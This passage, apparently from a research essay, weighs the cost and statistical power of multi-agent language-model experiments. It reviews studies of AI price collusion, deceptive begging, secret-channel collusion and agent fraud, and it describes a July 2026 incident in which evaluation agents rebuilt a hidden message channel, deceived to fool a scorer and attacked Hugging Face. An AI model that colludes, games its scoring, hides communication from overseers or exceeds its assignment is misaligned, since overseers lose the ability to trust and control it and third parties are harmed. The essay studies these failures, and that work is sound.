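If the environment were very slow, taking a second to process each action on a computer that rents for $1 an hour, the 40,000 actions would take 11 hours and add $11, or 0.3% of the total. An infinitely fast simulator could save only that $11, which is the limiting case of Amdahl's law. Anthropic's latest price cut, from $10 and $50 per million tokens, saves $920 on the same run.

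Short experiments are far cheaper. A run in which three sellers set prices for ten rounds, each reading 2,000 tokens and writing 300 per round, costs 84 cents. The table shows what the two experiments would cost with 299 runs, enough to see at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, and with 664 runs, enough to tell a prevalence of 36% from 26%.

| Experiment | One run | 299 runs | 664 runs |
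|---|---|---|---|
| Three sellers, 10 rounds | $0.84 | $250 | $560 |
| Ten agents, 4,000 actions each | $3,680 | $1.1 million | $2.4 million |

Even if the sellers wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each price, 299 markets would cost only about $1,200. The expense comes from long histories, in which the model has to process its instructions and memories again thousands of times.

### What the published repetitions can support

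Price therefore doesn't explain why even short experiments have so few runs. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at Microsoft Research, tested three sellers trading for ten rounds, with five runs for each of three sets of instructions. The study counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed high. One of the five runs was collusive with basic instructions, none were when the instructions also favoured long-term returns, and three were when the instructions added a patient, reward-seeking personality.

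Huang and colleagues suggest that the personality makes collusion more likely. But even if the last two sets of instructions had the same effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that all three collusive runs out of the ten fell in the same group of five. Across all 15 runs, four were collusive, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 8% to 55%. This shows little more than that collusion isn't a freak event under these instructions. The sellers could also message each other, so the collusion was not necessarily tacit, and nobody ran a forced-deviation test.

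In another of their tests, three agents queued for cheap time on one GPU, and an agent that finished a job could move another to the front. In four of six trials, the first agent promoted the last agent in the queue, and it never promoted the middle one. The middle agent was already next in line, so promoting it would have changed nothing. Its exclusion is therefore weak evidence that the other two plotted against it, although some of the first agent's written reasoning describes forming an alliance.

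Akkil and colleagues compared five towns with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The agents needed energy to survive and could vote on laws, trade, steal, fight and burn down buildings. All ten Claude agents survived without a recorded crime, while all ten Grok agents died within four days, amid violence and arson. The Gemini agents all survived despite constant crime. The GPT-5-mini agents died without casting a vote. In the mixed town, three agents survived.

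Each town ran "several times" and showed the same overall pattern each time, but the published results come from one representative run per town. If "several" means three, a pattern that appeared every time could still be missing from up to 63% of runs. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of model can make an enormous difference, but it can't show what share of Grok towns collapse.

The evidence for the finer comparisons is weaker. Akkil and colleagues report that Claude agents broke no rules in their own town but broke some in the mixed town, which they take as a sign that agents absorb the norms around them. They base this on three violations, all by the same agent, in 8,168 actions. For Grok, the violation rate fell much more, from 4.6% of actions in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, but this too comes from three agents in a single run. They present these findings as illustrations,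 not causal claims.

Many repetitions can also mislead if they all repeat the same thing. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a secret advantage in two four-player games. The advantage was either a private channel to one other player or a strategic hint for the pair, and the offer described it as unfair to the others. The four smallest models received 500 offers of each kind, and the rest received 100 of each. Ten models accepted at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer.

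By the rule of three, 100 refusals in a row put the acceptance rate below 3%, but only for that exact wording. Zeng and Rudzicz tried six wordings. With a neutral wording that didn't mention the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Another 10,000 offers in the original words would have measured the 0% more precisely without showing how the models respond to other descriptions. To study that, each wording counts as one observation, as each training run did for small agents. The experiment therefore has six observations per model and tool, all with wordings the researchers chose themselves.

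Zeng and Rudzicz used only four small models and three seeds to test what agents do with the tools. In a bluffing game, the rate at which players challenged other players' claims fell from 97.6% to 30.7% when they had a private channel, and their scores tripled. An effect that large is believable with three seeds, but an outcome that occurs in a third of runs has a 30% chance of not appearing in any of the three.

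Repetitions are also the only way to find out how much results vary by chance. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network where 10 fraudsters tried to trick 100 ordinary users into sending money, and tested 16 models as the fraudsters. The main results give one percentage of users defrauded for each model, with no margin of error. For DeepSeek-V3 it is 11%, but what appears to be the same set-up gives 12%, 15% and 18% elsewhere in the paper.

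If chance alone can move the result by seven points, the fall from 15% to 10% after the platform added warnings to fraudulent posts is weak evidence that the warnings worked. The fall to 3% after a monitor banned suspected fraudsters is more convincing. The largest effect in the paper is also more convincing, with the share of victims rising from 17% to 41% when fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 could coordinate in private. Ren and colleagues also simulated 1,100 agents at once, but one large network still counts as a single run.

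None of these experiments can show how often *training* produces a model that colludes. A finished model comes from one training run, and further conversations with it only add test episodes. Only developers can retrain such models, and even they get few comparisons. Anderson describes one comparison from Anthropic. Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending business, and Anthropic attributed this behaviour to business-specific training and to training that made the model resistant to hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out of a later model, the behaviour disappeared. That result is valuable, but measuring how often such training produces collusion would require hundreds of models trained with it and hundreds trained without it.

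### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents formed during an OpenAI evaluation that had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, each meant to work alone. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages through shared software, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

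An oversight in the benchmark made many of these agents' tasks impossible. Redwood Research, which published the same investigation, cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's targets can't be solved as intended. Stuck agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and a method that worked on every task would help them all. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the channel at that stage quickly joined in.

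The 90% doesn't describe agents in general because, as Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the channel unless it was already exploring how to cheat. The 700 are at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

Although the incident involved 1,200 agents, it counts as only one observation for estimating prevalence, and it has no comparison group whose tasks were all solvable. Anderson also reports that OpenAI cleared the original channel without noticing it and that the agents eventually set it up again, which makes a pure fluke less likely. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype not intended for release, but about 5% of the agents involved ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

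Even studying the records was expensive. METR estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI over six days. They had around 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. Reading 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each once would cost $52,000 at Fable 5.2's price. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that people didn't catch for some time. Anyone running a large experiment on language-model agents would have to pay for this kind of analysis as well as for the experiment itself.

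### What a small world could have represented

A small environment could have represented the incentives behind the incident. Suppose 20 agents each try to open a locked box, and a third of the boxes can't be opened. A flawed checker rewards any agent that knows the flaw, but an agent that experiments to find it gives up its own chance of success. The agents can leave marks in a shared storeroom. With small networks, a researcher could train hundreds of groups with different shares of impossible boxes and count how many groups learn to exploit the flaw together. This would test whether impossible tasks can cause such behaviour, which a researcher can't determine from a single incident. The researcher could also wipe the storeroom regularly to see whether that prevents cooperation.

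The comparison with trained agents is plausible. Redwood Research cites OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The agents may therefore have learned some of the behaviour from rewards.

How the agents discovered the channel would be much harder to represent. The real agents turned software meant for something else into a message board, but in the small world the designer has to build the storeroom. A simulator contains only the opportunities of this kind that its designer put in, knowingly or by mistake.

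A simulation with small networks would also leave out the agents' beliefs. The agents read the paper that describes the benchmark and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They then put a great deal of effort into deception meant to pass a check that didn't exist. They also divided up the work, and recruiters pressed other agents to volunteer for risky experiments. More than 50 agents were using the channel within a few hours of the first message, whereas small networks would first need many training episodes to give the marks in the storeroom any meaning.

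### What carries over from small agents

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that a catalogue of group failures can't show which interaction rules, information or mix of agents are enough to cause them. Small trained agents are well suited to searching for these causes. Suppose a researcher has 20 candidate rules that might make sellers collude. Training 330 pairs under each rule takes 6,600 runs, or about 21 minutes at the rate JaxMARL reached on the particle task. The researcher then has to test whether the most promising rule also makes language models collude, and a comparison of 664 ten-round markets costs about $560.

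The forced price cut experiment works almost the same way with language-model agents. A researcher could save a conversation between three language-model sellers after round 5, then continue it 20 times with one seller forced to cut its price in round 6 and 20 times without the cut. Comparing the two sets would show whether the other sellers punish the one that cut its price and whether the cut increases its profit. Each continuation requires running only the remaining rounds. The result would be precise but apply only to that conversation, so the researcher would have to repeat the experiment with others.

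Measuring more than one kind of harm is equally important. The Claude town had no recorded crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception of any town. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the town's accounts showed it had some. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search the logs for these cases, then checked them against the accounts. The check was essential because it confirmed only 12 of the 28 statements the model had flagged in the mixed town.

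As a control, Zeng and Rudzicz also offered the models useful tools that were open to every player. Qwen2.5-72B always accepted these, so its refusals of the unfair tools showed that it distinguished between fair and unfair ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools too, so its refusals of the unfair ones are weaker evidence that it made this distinction.

The sample-size formulas need no change, but the researcher has to decide what to count. For a claim about one model under one set of instructions, the sample size is the number of conversations. A claim about instructions in general needs many wordings, and a claim about language models in general needs many models.

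### Language, prior knowledge and shared training

A language model refused a tool under one description and accepted it under another, even though the games, tools and payoffs were the same. The small-agent experiments could not have predicted this, because a network trained only on payoffs receives no description and so can't fail in this way.

Language models also start with a lot of knowledge. The Q-learning sellers of 2020 needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, while some of the sellers tested by Huang and colleagues raised their prices together within ten rounds. The latter sellers could talk to each other, and their training text presumably included accounts of cartels and price wars. Results from small agents on how long collusion takes to develop therefore don't apply to language models. Prior knowledge could also make collusion less likely, since a model that knows competition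 law might refuse to fix prices.

Copies of one language model share their conventions from the start, unlike small agents from separate runs. About 95% of the agents in the July incident were copies of the same model. Anderson warns that failures can be highly correlated across copies, so whatever leads one astray is likely to affect many others. He also reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Researchers using a population of small networks with independent random starts would underestimate the risk of correlated failures.

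A trained pricing agent has no concept of being tested, but the agents in the July incident knew that something would score them and acted on their theories about it. In *Emergence World*, the instructions introduce the town by name as an "agent civilization". They tell agents that punching or intimidating others can raise their influence, and that violence is criminal. One model may take this as a serious prohibition and another as an invitation to play a game. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, more repetitions will measure their test behaviour more precisely but won't reveal any more about how they behave in real use.

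### Smaller models, batches and stand-ins

Using a smaller model saves money, but the results may not hold for larger models. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions from each developer to save money, and Zeng and Rudzicz ran their games on models small enough for a single GPU. Qwen2.5-7B accepted every unfair offer in the original wording, while Qwen2.5-72B refused them all. In the fraud simulation, replacing the model that played the ordinary users with a stronger one cut the share of victims from 11% to 1%. Cheap models are useful for finding mistakes in a set-up, but the final experiment has to use the model that the claim is about.

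Caching saves money without changing the model. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text stored from an earlier request. If 8,000 of the 10,000 tokens in each request were cached, the cost of simulating the town would fall from $3,680 to about $1,180, not counting the charge for storing the text. But the stored text has to match the beginning of the new request exactly. The *Emergence World* instructions give the time and weather, which change between requests, near the top, so researchers would have to move them to the end to benefit.

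Batch processing, in which the developer answers many requests together at a time it chooses, costs half the standard price on Anthropic's list for earlier models. It suits short games with many repetitions. A researcher could run 664 markets in step and send each round's requests as one batch. If each batch took an hour, ten rounds would take ten hours. The town would need 4,000 batches in sequence, because every action depends on the one before, and these would take 167 days.

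A researcher could also record a language model's choices in a few thousand markets and train a small network to imitate them. The network would run inside an accelerator-native environment, where thousands of repetitions cost very little. It would be reliable only in situations like those in the recordings, and it couldn't respond to new wording. The researcher would therefore have to compare it with the real model for every new market rule, which would cost about $84 for 100 ten-round markets.
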